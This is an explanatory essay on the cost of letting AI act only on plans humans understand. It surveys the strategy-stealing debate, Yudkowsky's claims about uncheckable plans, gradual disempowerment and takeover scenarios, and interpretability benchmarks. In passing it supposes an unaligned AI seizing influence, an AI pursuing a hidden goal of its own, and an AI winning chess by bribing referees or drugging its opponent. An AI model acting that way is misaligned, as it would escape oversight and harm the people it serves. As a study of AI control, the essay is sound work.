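# What it costs to let AI act only on plans that people can understand

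## What it means to require plans people can understand

A comprehension requirement is a rule that an AI may carry out a plan only if its human owners understand why the plan should work. The rule may exclude some good plans because they are too hard for anyone to understand. Paul Christiano, then an AI alignment researcher at OpenAI, described this problem in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that its owner cannot understand. The owner can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it. Christiano said that an owner who always rejects such plans is "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

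Christiano thought this problem would arise before AI beats people at everything. An AI system can be far ahead of its owner in one field while lagging behind in many others.

### How the rule takes options away

A simple planning program generates candidate plans, scores each one on how well it should serve the owner's goal, and picks the one with the best score. In classical planning, a branch of AI that deals with sequences of actions, the score is the sum of the costs assigned to the plan's actions, and the best plan is the one that reaches the goal with the lowest total. A comprehension requirement removes every plan the owner cannot understand before the AI picks the best of the rest.

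Write S for the set of all plans the AI can find, U for the plans in S that the owner understands, and V(p) for the value of plan p to the owner. The cost of the requirement is a difference between two maxima:

Cost = (highest V(p) among all plans in S) − (highest V(p) among the plans in U)

Since U is a part of S, the cost can never be negative. It also depends little on how many plans the rule removes. An AI might find a million plans of which the owner can follow only ten, but if the best plan is one of the ten, the cost is zero. Or the owner might be able to follow every plan but one, and that one might be worth more than all the others. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) similarly argues that restricting the choice of predictive model reduces accuracy only if the permitted set contains no accurate model, so it is a mistake to assume in advance that accuracy will fall.

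Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) brought this idea into machine learning theory in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. Because there is no agreed definition of an interpretable model, they left the term undefined and studied the effect of requiring interpretability, whatever it means. They considered programs that sort inputs into two classes, such as medical images with and without signs of disease. The best interpretable program can be no more accurate than the best program overall, and the difference between their error rates is the accuracy lost to the restriction.

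However, a learning program has only a limited sample of data for estimating each candidate's true error rate. When there are very many candidates, one of them may fit the sample by luck. A smaller set leaves less room for lucky fits, so the restricted learner can end up with the better result even though the best candidate open to it is no better. Something similar should hold for plans. The AI's score is only an estimate of V, so an owner who lets the AI choose freely gets the plan with the highest score, which may not be the plan with the highest value. In practice, an owner who requires understandable plans can lose less than the cost defined above, and can even gain.

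Dziugaite and colleagues allow one representation of a program to count as interpretable and another not in their model, even if the two give identical answers on every input. A plan likewise passes or fails together with its rationale. The accelerator design might fail with the inscrutable argument and pass with a clearer one, although the engineers would build the same machine.

### Understanding, checking and waiting for results

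How many plans the rule excludes depends on what a plan must do to pass. A useful distinction, between understandable courses of action and evaluable ones, comes from a comment thread on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The thread discussed *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019), which examines the assumption that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence has an equally effective counterpart for a similarly sized group of humans. Some readers found the post's terms confusing, and one of them, riceissa, listed six distinctions the terms might refer to, ending with this one.

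In riceissa's wording, a course of action is understandable if a person with no AI assistants can understand the rationale behind it. It is evaluable if the person has some procedure for evaluating the rationale with the help of AI assistants. Wei Dai, whom riceissa credited with the distinction, replied that this ran two things together: what ends up in the person's head, and how much AI help the person gets. In Wei Dai's version, a plan is understandable if the person comes to grasp its rationale in their own mind, and an AI may answer questions or give video lectures along the way. A plan is evaluable if the person runs or takes part in a procedure that returns a score for it, whether or not they ever grasp the whole. Wei Dai wanted to keep cases like the Chinese Room out of the "understandable" class. (That is the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no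 Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.)

Christiano answered that he did not use the two words this way, but the distinction does not depend on his usage. Wei Dai's version is more useful here because the cost depends on how much help people get. A manager who could never follow a plan alone may understand it after a week with a good AI tutor. U then grows, and the cost may fall, even though the rule is just as strict.

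riceissa also left room for plans that are "not even evaluable". For those, the only standard left is results. Christiano had described it in the interview: someone running a company does not care how the AI makes its decisions, so long as profits are high. He had serious safety concerns about that approach and wanted to move towards rewarding decisions whose merits people can see for themselves.

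A furniture company's AI might propose closing the main warehouse and opening a new one in a smaller town 200 kilometres away. If the directors require a plan they can understand, they approve it only once they can follow the reasons, for example that more orders now come from the north and that the lower rent will cover the cost of the move within three years. They may ask an AI to explain the freight forecasts to them. But if the real case for the town rests on thousands of small correlations between orders, weather and drivers' shifts, which nobody can understand as a whole, the directors reject the plan even though it would save a lot of money.

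If a plan only has to be evaluable, the directors can split the case for it into pieces. One AI system checks the rents, another looks for flaws in the demand forecast, the directors settle any small disputes that reach them, and the procedure produces a score. The directors might then approve the move because it scored high, even though nobody in the company could explain why this town is better than a neighboring one.

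Under the results standard, the directors let the AI move the warehouse, then check the profits two years later. This keeps every plan available, but it catches no mistakes before the company signs the lease. Profits may also look healthy while something the directors care about but did not measure, such as driver fatigue, gets worse.

People who understand the reasoning behind a plan can usually score it too, so they can evaluate nearly all the plans they understand, plus some they don't. Requiring only that people can evaluate a plan, rather than understand it, should therefore reduce the loss in performance or leave it unchanged, but only if their scores are reliable.

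### What there is to understand, and who has to understand it

A director who asks to understand the warehouse proposal could be asking about the plan or about the program that produced it. Understanding the plan means knowing why the roads, rents and customers should make the move save money, while understanding the program means knowing how it turned its data into a recommendation. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) make this distinction in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*. They cite the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that people can understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing every detail of the model's computation. Zhu, Lu and Ding add that people still need evidence that the model's results describe the phenomenon.

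Cynthia Rudin's influential paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) says that an interpretable model is usually one whose form has been constrained so that people can use it or so that it respects known facts about its subject. A short list of if-then rules would be an example. A black-box model is a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be. Rudin also counts models that a company keeps secret as black boxes, but secrecy is a separate problem. A post-hoc explanation typically comes from a second, simpler model built afterwards to imitate most of what the black box does.

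Rudin thinks the word "explanation" is misleading here. If the second model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about the black box in the other 10%. Even a second model that agrees almost perfectly may misrepresent how the first one works. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a person leaving jail will be arrested again. The model uses age and criminal history but not race, though both correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race. Other explanations leave out too much. A map of the image regions that most influence a network can look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", because it shows which regions matter but not how the network uses them. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model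 for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) likewise warns insurers that post-hoc methods only approximate the logic of a black box and can mislead.

A comprehension requirement, as defined at the start, applies to the plan. A black-box model may produce a plan that any director can follow once it is presented, in which case nothing is lost by requiring comprehension, even though nobody understands the model. An explanation written afterwards can also satisfy the requirement without matching how the AI found the plan, as long as it is true of the world and gives enough reason to act. The mismatch matters more if the owner suspects that the AI proposed the plan for some other purpose. Statistical work on interpretability mostly compares models, so it bears on plans only indirectly.

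*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates what explaining a plan might involve with a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who does not know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so the tucking looks like a wasted step. The planning program can either give up its best plan for one that makes sense to the person, or keep its best plan and correct the person's picture of the robot. In the Fetch case only the correction works, because every plan that moves the block includes the tuck. The program only has to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) combines both approaches in one program, which weighs the length of the explanation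 against how much worse a plan that needs less explaining would be. A constant sets how heavily the loss in plan quality counts, and when it is high enough, the program keeps its own best plan and explains it.

This is encouraging, but Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the person can plan as well as the machine once both have the same facts. That assumption is harmless for a block and a robot arm, but it leaves out the difficulty with the particle accelerator, whose owner might know every relevant fact and still be unable to see why the design is the best one.

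It also matters who has to understand the plan. In the warehouse case, it might be the company's owner, one of its logistics experts or a safety regulator. Zhu and colleagues hold that how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why. In their example, a materials scientist and a local community's representative may both know enough about a new technology to do their own jobs, though they know different things about it. Each person has their own set U, so more plans are allowed in the warehouse case if at least one of the three people must understand them than if all three must.

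In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want whoever decides whether to approve an advanced AI system to show understanding through five abilities: to reason with it, explain it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They are concerned that the documents used in approval, some of them now written by AI, can look coherent without anyone having understood the matter. For decisions with very high stakes, they expect the understanding to be spread across several people and documents. It then starts to become hard to distinguish a plan people can understand from one they can evaluate, as Wei Dai had noticed would happen once a procedure involves other people.

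If the directors need six weeks to understand a plan, it is delayed, which is a separate problem from having to give up plans they can never understand.

### Four views and what divides them

People disagree about how much is lost by excluding plans that people can't understand. One view is that the loss will grow, because an AI limited to actions people can understand cannot match a superhuman strategy, and such strategies will make up more and more of what AI has to offer. A second view, represented by Rudin, is that understandable models often lose little or no accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful features. A third, close to Christiano's hopes, is that checking can replace understanding, so that owners can safely accept plans they could never have understood. A fourth is that the benefits of understanding make up for the loss. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better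 at It* (2026) gives one reason: until someone can independently confirm that AI is reliable, the check on it "needs humans who understand".

Some of these views are compatible, since Rudin's could be right about credit scores and the handicap view about particle accelerators. Where they conflict, much depends on whether people can follow the better plans that a more capable AI will find. If they can follow enough of them, they need not give up more by requiring plans they understand. The handicap view holds only if people can't follow most of the best new plans.

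Another dispute is whether an AI could search without restriction, find the best plan and then teach its owner why it is best, as with the robot's tucked arm. If so, the teaching would take time and effort, and the owner would lose no options. But people may be unable to understand some rationales, however well the AI explains them, and the owner would still have to give up the plans that depend on them.

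If people can score a plan reliably without understanding it, owners can replace the requirement that people understand plans with the looser one that people can evaluate them, and recover much of what they gave up. But if checks work only when somebody understands what is being checked, owners who drop the requirement also lose their way of telling good plans from bad ones.

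## The view that the requirement is a growing handicap

An owner who insists on understandable plans loses the value of the plans the rule excludes, and may also lose customers, land or political influence to a competitor who drops the rule and uses those plans. This is the main worry behind the handicap view, which took shape in a debate about what would happen if people with aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what they want, shared the world with AI that doesn't.

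### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's 2019 post starts from an example in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will then go to things people like is reasonable only if people can use their resources as effectively as the AI uses its own. If the AI is much better at gaining influence, its share could grow from 1% to nearly everything.

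The strategy-stealing assumption holds that if an unaligned AI can get rich by some method, an aligned AI can get rich by the same method and put the money in its owner's bank account. Christiano asks only that people gain "flexible" influence, which they can use later, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used.

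The step from equal effectiveness to a 99% share comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a total of 1. The shares may depend on a fact about the world that no player knows. The games are symmetric, so a player's share depends on the actions chosen and not on who the player is. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can get at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average if it knows how the other players choose their actions.

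In the proof, one of 100 players is the unaligned AI, which picks its action at random with certain probabilities. Each of the other 99 players copies those probabilities and draws independently. Nothing then distinguishes the AI from any other player, so all 100 expect the same share, and the 99 together expect 99%. The proof holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. If the rival is a larger group, the majority splits into groups of the rival's size, and each group copies the rival.

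The proof fails if the 99 can't or won't play what the rival plays. Owners with a comprehension requirement may be in that position. If they can't understand the rival's best action, they won't let their AI take it, and Taylor's result no longer guarantees their share.

The same thing could happen in ordinary business. The furniture company's directors might reject the inscrutable plan for a new warehouse while a competitor's directors approve a similar one. The competitor then delivers more cheaply and wins customers. The furniture company loses some of its existing sales as well as the savings it would have made by moving.

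### Wei Dai's objection and Christiano's reply

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai saw a "fundamental tension" between an AI that respects its user's preferences and an AI that can compete. One mistake users make is failing to understand, and so failing to copy, a complex or subtle strategy. Wei Dai later remarked in passing that an AI that only performs actions a human can understand "can't 'steal' a superhuman strategy", and took this as a reason to think Christiano must have had evaluable plans in mind.

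Wei Dai also listed "cryptic strategies" among the ways the assumption could fail. These are long-term strategies that the aligned AI can't observe or can't understand, for example because it serves people who can't. The comprehension requirement matters only when the strategy can't be understood, as when a rival does everything in the open and people still have no idea why it is winning. It doesn't matter if a rival secretly buys up a company's suppliers, because anyone would understand that once they found out.

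Wei Dai never set this out as a full argument, but it might go like this:

1. The best strategies that a very capable AI can find are often ones people can't understand, and they are clearly better than the best ones people can understand.
2. An AI under a comprehension requirement never carries out strategies its owners can't understand.
3. Some rivals let their AI carry them out.
4. The advantage this gives those rivals adds up over time, until it outweighs the careful owners' head start in resources.
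5. So owners who keep the requirement will lose influence to rivals who don't.

Christiano replied that the aligned AI he was imagining "just uses whatever procedure the unaligned AI originally used to find that strategy", rather than watching its rival and copying what it sees. This answers the worry about secret strategies, since an AI that can search equally well doesn't need to see what the rival found. It also helps with Taylor's point that the best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you have, so copying a rival's actions may not help. The aligned AI would need the rival's method for choosing a strategy to fit its circumstances, and it isn't obvious how to infer that method from the rival's behavior.

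Wei Dai asked how an AI that serves people's short-term wishes could use the planning procedure of an AI with a long-term goal. Christiano answered that it would look for a strategy that is useful for many different long-term goals, and could ask the user later what to do with the influence it gained. Wei Dai objected that the user might not recognize the value of some resources, such as a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano thought the user only had to expect what rivals were gathering to prove more useful. The AI would then do better, in the user's own view, by gathering the same things.

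Wei Dai answered this with the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. A human player may know that the AI is taking up better positions on the board, but that doesn't help the player find a good move. The player can only hand over every decision to another AI that plays to win on their behalf.

I think the chess example shows that Christiano's reply works only if the careful owner lets the AI act on plans that the owner can't understand. If the owner's AI searches as well as the rival's, both find the same plans, but only the rival is free to use the best one whether or not anyone understands it. An equally good search therefore doesn't remove the handicap that the requirement creates.

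Christiano seems to accept this. The AI he would deploy learns from an even smarter AI, whose judgments about resources reflect everything that unaligned AIs know. He added that the user might not be able to tell whether they were in control of the situation. He also discussed narrow value learning, in which the AI learns a user's smaller goals, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday. He thought an agent trained only this way probably couldn't compete well enough for the strategy-stealing argument to apply. So he and Wei Dai disagreed about whether an AI could stay under human control without a comprehension requirement, which Christiano wasn't defending.

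### Yudkowsky's stronger claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that people could check the plans that matter most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that an AI smarter than us in some domain will consider options we don't, so we can't foresee all of its options. He also argues that we only partly understand the world its outputs would affect, so we can't tell by inspecting an output whether the results will be good.

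Yudkowsky then applies this to what he calls a pivotal act, an action big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already perform such an act themselves, he argues, the AI's plan must rely on facts they don't know, and they won't be able to work out everything the plan would do. He concludes that no pivotal output is "humanly checkable", and that an AI whose plans and all their effects you can understand in advance "is much weaker than humans in that domain".

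This goes further than Wei Dai's objection, because it implies that owners could not fall back on plans they can evaluate. But it also sets a higher standard than the comprehension requirement does. A doctor can understand why a vaccine should work without knowing everything it will do in every patient. Yudkowsky might answer that a hostile AI could hide something deadly among the untraced effects. That may well be right, but it would show that the requirement gives little protection, not that it is a large handicap.

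Several articles from Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, try to explain why the best plans would be ones people wouldn't think of. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if it has too many possible strategies, with too little pattern to them, for us to search through all the best ones, and if we can't easily tell from what we know about the domain that a goal is impossible. The human brain, the internet and the real world are rich in this sense, but tic-tac-toe as an abstract game is not.

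Even a game with simple rules offers many more options when someone plays it in the real world. According to *Real is rich*, someone who wants to win a real game of chess could bribe the referees, drug the opponent or switch the pieces while nobody is looking. An AI that searches all its possible actions, not just the legal moves, has far more options than its owner is likely to consider.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) applies the idea to agents, calling an agent uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that the program won't knock the board over. At tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than us overall, because even a weaker program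 can surprise us by searching in places where people have trouble looking.

Uncontainability is "strong" when the agent uses facts we don't know. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They might think of bringing in cold water from the river, but they wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a better solution, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. *AGI Ruin* uses the same example to explain why a superintelligence might seem to defeat us by "magic".

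The example doesn't fully support the handicap view. As *Strong uncontainability* defines the term, people fail to see that a strategy would work "without being told further background facts". A patient teacher could explain to an intelligent person in the 11th century that a gas gets hot when you compress it and cools when it expands, and the plan for the air conditioner would then pass a comprehension requirement. *Strong uncontainability* also has an example where teaching wouldn't help, a chimpanzee that comes across an air conditioner, but it leaves open whether people would ever be in the chimpanzee's position.

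### Versions from 2025 and 2026

The handicap view appears in recent work on gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in companies, armies and governments, without any AI seizing power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), companies that don't let AI guide their decisions are "outpaced by competitors who do". Replacing human managers soon looks inevitable, though nobody set out to give up authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly predicts that commanders will prefer AI to human operators because it is faster and perhaps cheaper, and that military operations will become too opaque and complex for people to oversee.

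Both arguments also count losses from delay, which are a separate problem. A committee that takes a week to decide what a rival's AI decides in a second would lose even if it understood every plan. Speed and low prices put pressure on owners to drop the requirement, but they aren't evidence that plans people can't understand are better.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI that works alone. Such a team might outperform people working without AI even if its members have a distorted understanding of what is going on, or if its output doesn't reflect human values. The furniture company's toughest competitor may therefore be another furniture company run by people who do what their AI suggests.

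*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes a loop in which governments delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation comes to look inefficient. People then get less practice and lose the skills they would need to contest those decisions, until they can't contest them at all. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano mentions that people today often have to understand an AI system quite well before they put it to work, but that AI may take over the job of understanding it. In either case people would be able to follow fewer plans, and the requirement could become a greater handicap even if AI stopped improving.

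### How well the premises hold up

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replies directly to *AGI Ruin* and challenges the first premise. Yudkowsky expects AI to think in very alien ways and to know many things that people don't, but Christiano thinks this is unclear. AI may instead learn most of its science through explicit reasoning that looks much like human science. In that case a superhuman plan might be very long, but people could follow each step. Or AI's main advantage might be speed, and the requirement would then mostly cause delays. Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong that people couldn't verify an AI's proposals, since in research and development verifying something is usually much easier than coming up with it.

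Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team also responded to Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). The claim that powerful AI will search options we can't foresee was among those they agreed with most, but the claim that no output that humans can check is powerful enough to save the world was among the most controversial. One person rejected the second claim because verifying is easier than generating, and another because they didn't accept the idea of a pivotal act. A comment elsewhere in the survey suggested that "an understandable human-timescale strategy is probably enough". Eight people from one company are too few to resolve the question, but their answers show that someone can expect AI to find plans we would never think of and still believe that understandable plans are enough.

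Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, was fairly optimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025. He expects to notice problems before they arise, and thinks researchers can already work on overseeing superhuman systems by trial and error. But he and Wiblin also discussed why success with current systems isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones.

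I don't think anyone has established the first premise. The arguments about rich domains make it plausible that AI will find excellent plans that people wouldn't have found. They don't show how many of those plans people still couldn't understand after a good explanation, or how much better such plans would be than the best understandable one. But even a small advantage might be enough to win a war or a race for a patent.

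The third premise, that rivals don't face the same limit, depends a lot on who the rivals are. An unaligned AI has no reason to limit itself to plans people understand. But two furniture companies in the same country may answer to the same courts and regulators. If the law makes both follow the requirement, both give up some good plans and neither falls behind. Countries could in principle agree on something similar. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that it may be safer for everyone if even an adversary's forces stay under human control, because fully autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than a human enemy.

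A rival who drops the requirement also takes a risk, because the AI may have overestimated its plan or may be pursuing a goal of its own. But if reckless owners ruin themselves, that may not leave the careful ones ahead. Christiano worries about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The reckless owner loses out in that case, but the resources go to the AI, and everyone else then faces a stronger competitor.

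If careful owners are in the majority, they may not need to match their rivals' strategies at all. Taylor also proved that there are symmetric games in which any majority can get nearly everything. In one, the players who choose the most popular action split the whole prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random action, and if there are 1,000 actions, an outsider has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. In the real world, a majority might set the rules, or coordinate to shut down unaligned AI, as Shah suggested in a comment on Christiano's post. The same theorem implies that careful owners in the minority can end up with almost nothing in games like this.

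For the fourth premise, it matters a great deal whether the requirement reduces owners' resources once or keeps slowing their growth. Suppose careful owners start with 99% of all resources and a rival has the other 1%. If the owners lose 5% of their resources once, their share falls only to about 98.9%. But if the requirement slows their growth to 5% a year while the rival grows by 6%, the rival catches up after nearly 500 years. If the rival grows by 10% a year, it takes about a century, and at 50% it takes about 13 years. I made these numbers up to illustrate how quickly a rival that grows much faster can overcome a huge head start.

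Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. Careful owners might watch a rival's plan for a year or two, work out why it succeeded, and then use it themselves. They would always be somewhat behind, but the gap wouldn't necessarily grow. If they never work it out, and the rival's AI keeps finding better plans of the same kind, the gap will keep growing.

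## The view that understandable models lose little accuracy

The handicap view assumes that the best option people can understand is clearly worse than the best option overall. Researchers can measure the difference for programs that predict an outcome from a table of data. They train an interpretable model and a black-box model on the same data and compare how many mistakes each makes. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the two usually do about equally well where the stakes are high. If she is right, people who insist on a model they can understand usually lose almost no accuracy in those cases.

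### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

The dispute goes back to *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, in which the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) contrasted statisticians who first assume how nature produced their data with people who let an algorithm find whatever function predicts best. He defended the algorithmic approach, partly because many different models often fit the same data equally well, so statisticians can't tell which of them describes nature. He called this "Rashomon". He also argued that the best predictions require complicated models, a conflict between simplicity and accuracy that he called "Occam".

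In a 2019 journal paper against explaining black boxes, Rudin calls it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". The word "necessarily" makes this a modest claim, since one interpretable model that matches a black box's accuracy is enough to prove it. Rudin went further in a 2020 talk, saying that interpretable models don't seem to lose any accuracy in high-stakes decisions, and that people who understand a model can find its faults and end up with a more accurate one. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubt that anyone ever needs a black box for such decisions, and complain that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Some of the apparent trade-off may therefore come from a lack of effort.

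Rudin describes how a parole board turned down Glenn Rodriguez because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether someone will reoffend. Rodriguez could have checked the calculation if the score had come from a short public formula. But COMPAS is also a trade secret, so the case is as much an argument against secrecy as against complexity.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman seems to have used "simple" to mean only linear models and unoptimized decision trees. A linear model adds the same amount of risk for every extra year of age, so it can't represent a risk that stays flat until 50 and then climbs. Modern computers can fit such a curve, or search for the most accurate tree of a given size, and people can still read the result. Rudin also thinks that Breiman's Rashomon effect helps explain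 why accurate models don't have to be complex.

### Why the good models may include a simple one

A Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. If an owner is willing to lose a small amount of accuracy, ε, the set is:

R(ε) = all models whose error is at most (the lowest possible error) + ε

If at least one model in this set is interpretable, the owner can have it and lose no more than ε.

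A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model if simple models are spread fairly evenly among the complicated ones. For example, you can usually draw a staircase with a few steps that stays close to a smooth curve. If the set is so large that you can change a good model quite a lot, in any direction, without making it much worse, one of those changes will probably turn it into a simple model. A tiny set may not contain one.

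Understandable models can lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose an alarm goes off only when an odd number of its 20 switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. A model that ignores even one switch predicts the alarm no better than a coin toss. The correct rule fits in one sentence, but no small decision tree, or model that adds up each switch's separate effect, comes close to its accuracy.

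Rashomon sets tend to be larger when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a perfect rule predicts who will fall ill, except that chance reverses the outcome for a fraction η of people. A model that agrees with the rule for a share a of people is then right for a share a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η, so noise multiplies the accuracy gap between any two models by 1 − 2η. Without noise, a simple model that agrees with the rule 90% of the time is 10 percentage points less accurate than the rule. If chance reverses 40% of outcomes, the rule is right 60% of the time and the simple model 58%. Crime, illness and unpaid debts all depend a lot on chance, which may be why Rudin's view holds up well in those areas.

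The inputs also have to mean something to people. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, imagine a bank that turns down a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. The explanation is clear only to someone who knows what the bank means by character. The researchers asked volunteers how well they understood each column of two datasets, one about customers leaving a telecoms company and one about physical signs of smoking. They took the ten most useful columns and kept the five that people understood best. A model using those five still classified people well. The researchers haven't yet tested whether these explanations help anyone.

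### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, is one of the most accurate interpretable models for tables. It adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few pair terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each f can be any shape the data support. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how the program learns the curves. It takes one input, fits a very small decision tree to the errors that remain, and uses the tree to adjust that input's curve. It then moves to the next input, and cycles through them all many times. Taking turns makes the program less likely to attribute a shared effect to only one of two related inputs. The program also looks for pairs of inputs that matter in combination,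 repeats the process on different samples of the data, and averages the results. To make a prediction, it looks up each input's value in a table and adds the resulting numbers.

The furniture company could use an EBM to predict whether a delivery will be late. With made-up numbers, the sum for one delivery might look like this:

| Term | This delivery | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 |
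| Distance | 180 km | +0.8 |
| Weather | Snow | +0.9 |
| Driver's experience | 6 years | −0.4 |
| Distance and weather together | 180 km in snow | +0.3 |
| Total | | −0.4 |

The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the total into a probability, here about 40%. If clear weather contributes −0.1 and the pair term drops to zero, the total is −1.7 and the probability is about 15%. A manager can see exactly why the two forecasts differ and can check whether the whole distance curve makes sense. Both get harder with 200 inputs and dozens of pairs. An EBM also misses most effects that depend on three or more inputs at once, unless someone adds terms for them.

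### What the benchmarks found

Many of these comparisons use a measure called AUROC. When a model predicts a disease, AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random person who has the disease than to a random person who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Liyanage and Thayasivam list scores from the EBM's own documentation for three well-known datasets. The EBM scored 0.928 at predicting high incomes, against 0.927 for XGBoost, a popular black-box model that adds up many decision trees. Both scored 0.981 at detecting card fraud. On heart disease, the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851. Developers tend to pick datasets that suit their product, so larger tests by other people are more informative.

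Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 12 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Nine predict numbers and seven sort cases into two classes. Four do both and are counted twice in the paper's total of 16. At predicting numbers, the EBM came first and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, came second, though the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Linear models were near the bottom. At sorting cases into classes, the EBM had a small lead and most of the others were hard to tell apart.

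Billa and colleagues didn't include any black-box models, so their results can't show how much accuracy people lose by avoiding them. The results do support Rudin's reading of Breiman, because someone who equates "simple" with "linear" will greatly overestimate the loss. But symbolic regression, which did very well on small datasets, fell behind on large ones, where its equations stayed short. Billa and colleagues suspect that its strong preference for short equations kept it from capturing finer patterns. A limit on complexity may therefore reduce accuracy more when the data contain more patterns to learn.

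The best recent evidence for Rudin comes from medicine. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a 2022 US health survey with 442,067 respondents to predict who had ever had a heart attack. Earlier models reached an AUROC of about 0.89, partly because they could see whether a person already had a diagnosis of heart disease or had had a chest scan. Without those two inputs, every model lost about 0.05, and the ten models the researchers tried ended up very close together:

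| Model | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Pretrained black box | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost | Black box, many decision trees | 0.8439 |
| EBM | Interpretable | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Black box, many decision trees | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable, linear | 0.8405 |

Before the tests, the researchers decided to treat any difference below 0.005 as too small to matter, and the EBM was within that margin of every other model. It also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. At first, the EBM detected 89% of men's heart attacks but only 75% of women's. The researchers cut this gap to about one percentage point by editing the model's curves, but they got nearly the same result with XGBoost by using different cutoffs for men and women.

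Even plain logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model here. The survey answers seem to contain limited information about heart attacks, which almost any sensible method can extract. This is an example of a large Rashomon set, but the study provides little evidence about problems where the data contain more information to extract.

TabArena, a public leaderboard, covers a wider range of problems. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, went through 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They rank models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. They also report "improvability", the percentage by which the best model on each dataset has a lower error than the model in question, averaged over all datasets. Cheng,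 Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the full leaderboard as it stood in late October 2026, when it had 99 entries:

| Entry | Elo, 2025 | Elo, late 2026 | Improvability, 2025 | Improvability, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best EBM | 1,292 | 1,254 | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| Best CatBoost | 1,489 | 1,400 | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Highest-rated model | 1,569 | 1,957 | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The EBM was in 58th place by then. The ratings implied that the top model would beat it about 83% of the time in 2025 and about 98% in late 2026. A win can be tiny, like CatBoost's on the heart attack survey, but the size of the EBM's losses also seems to have grown. The improvability figures suggest that switching from the EBM to the top model would have cut errors by very roughly 9% in 2025 and 17% in late 2026. The same calculation gives 0.6% for the heart attack survey.

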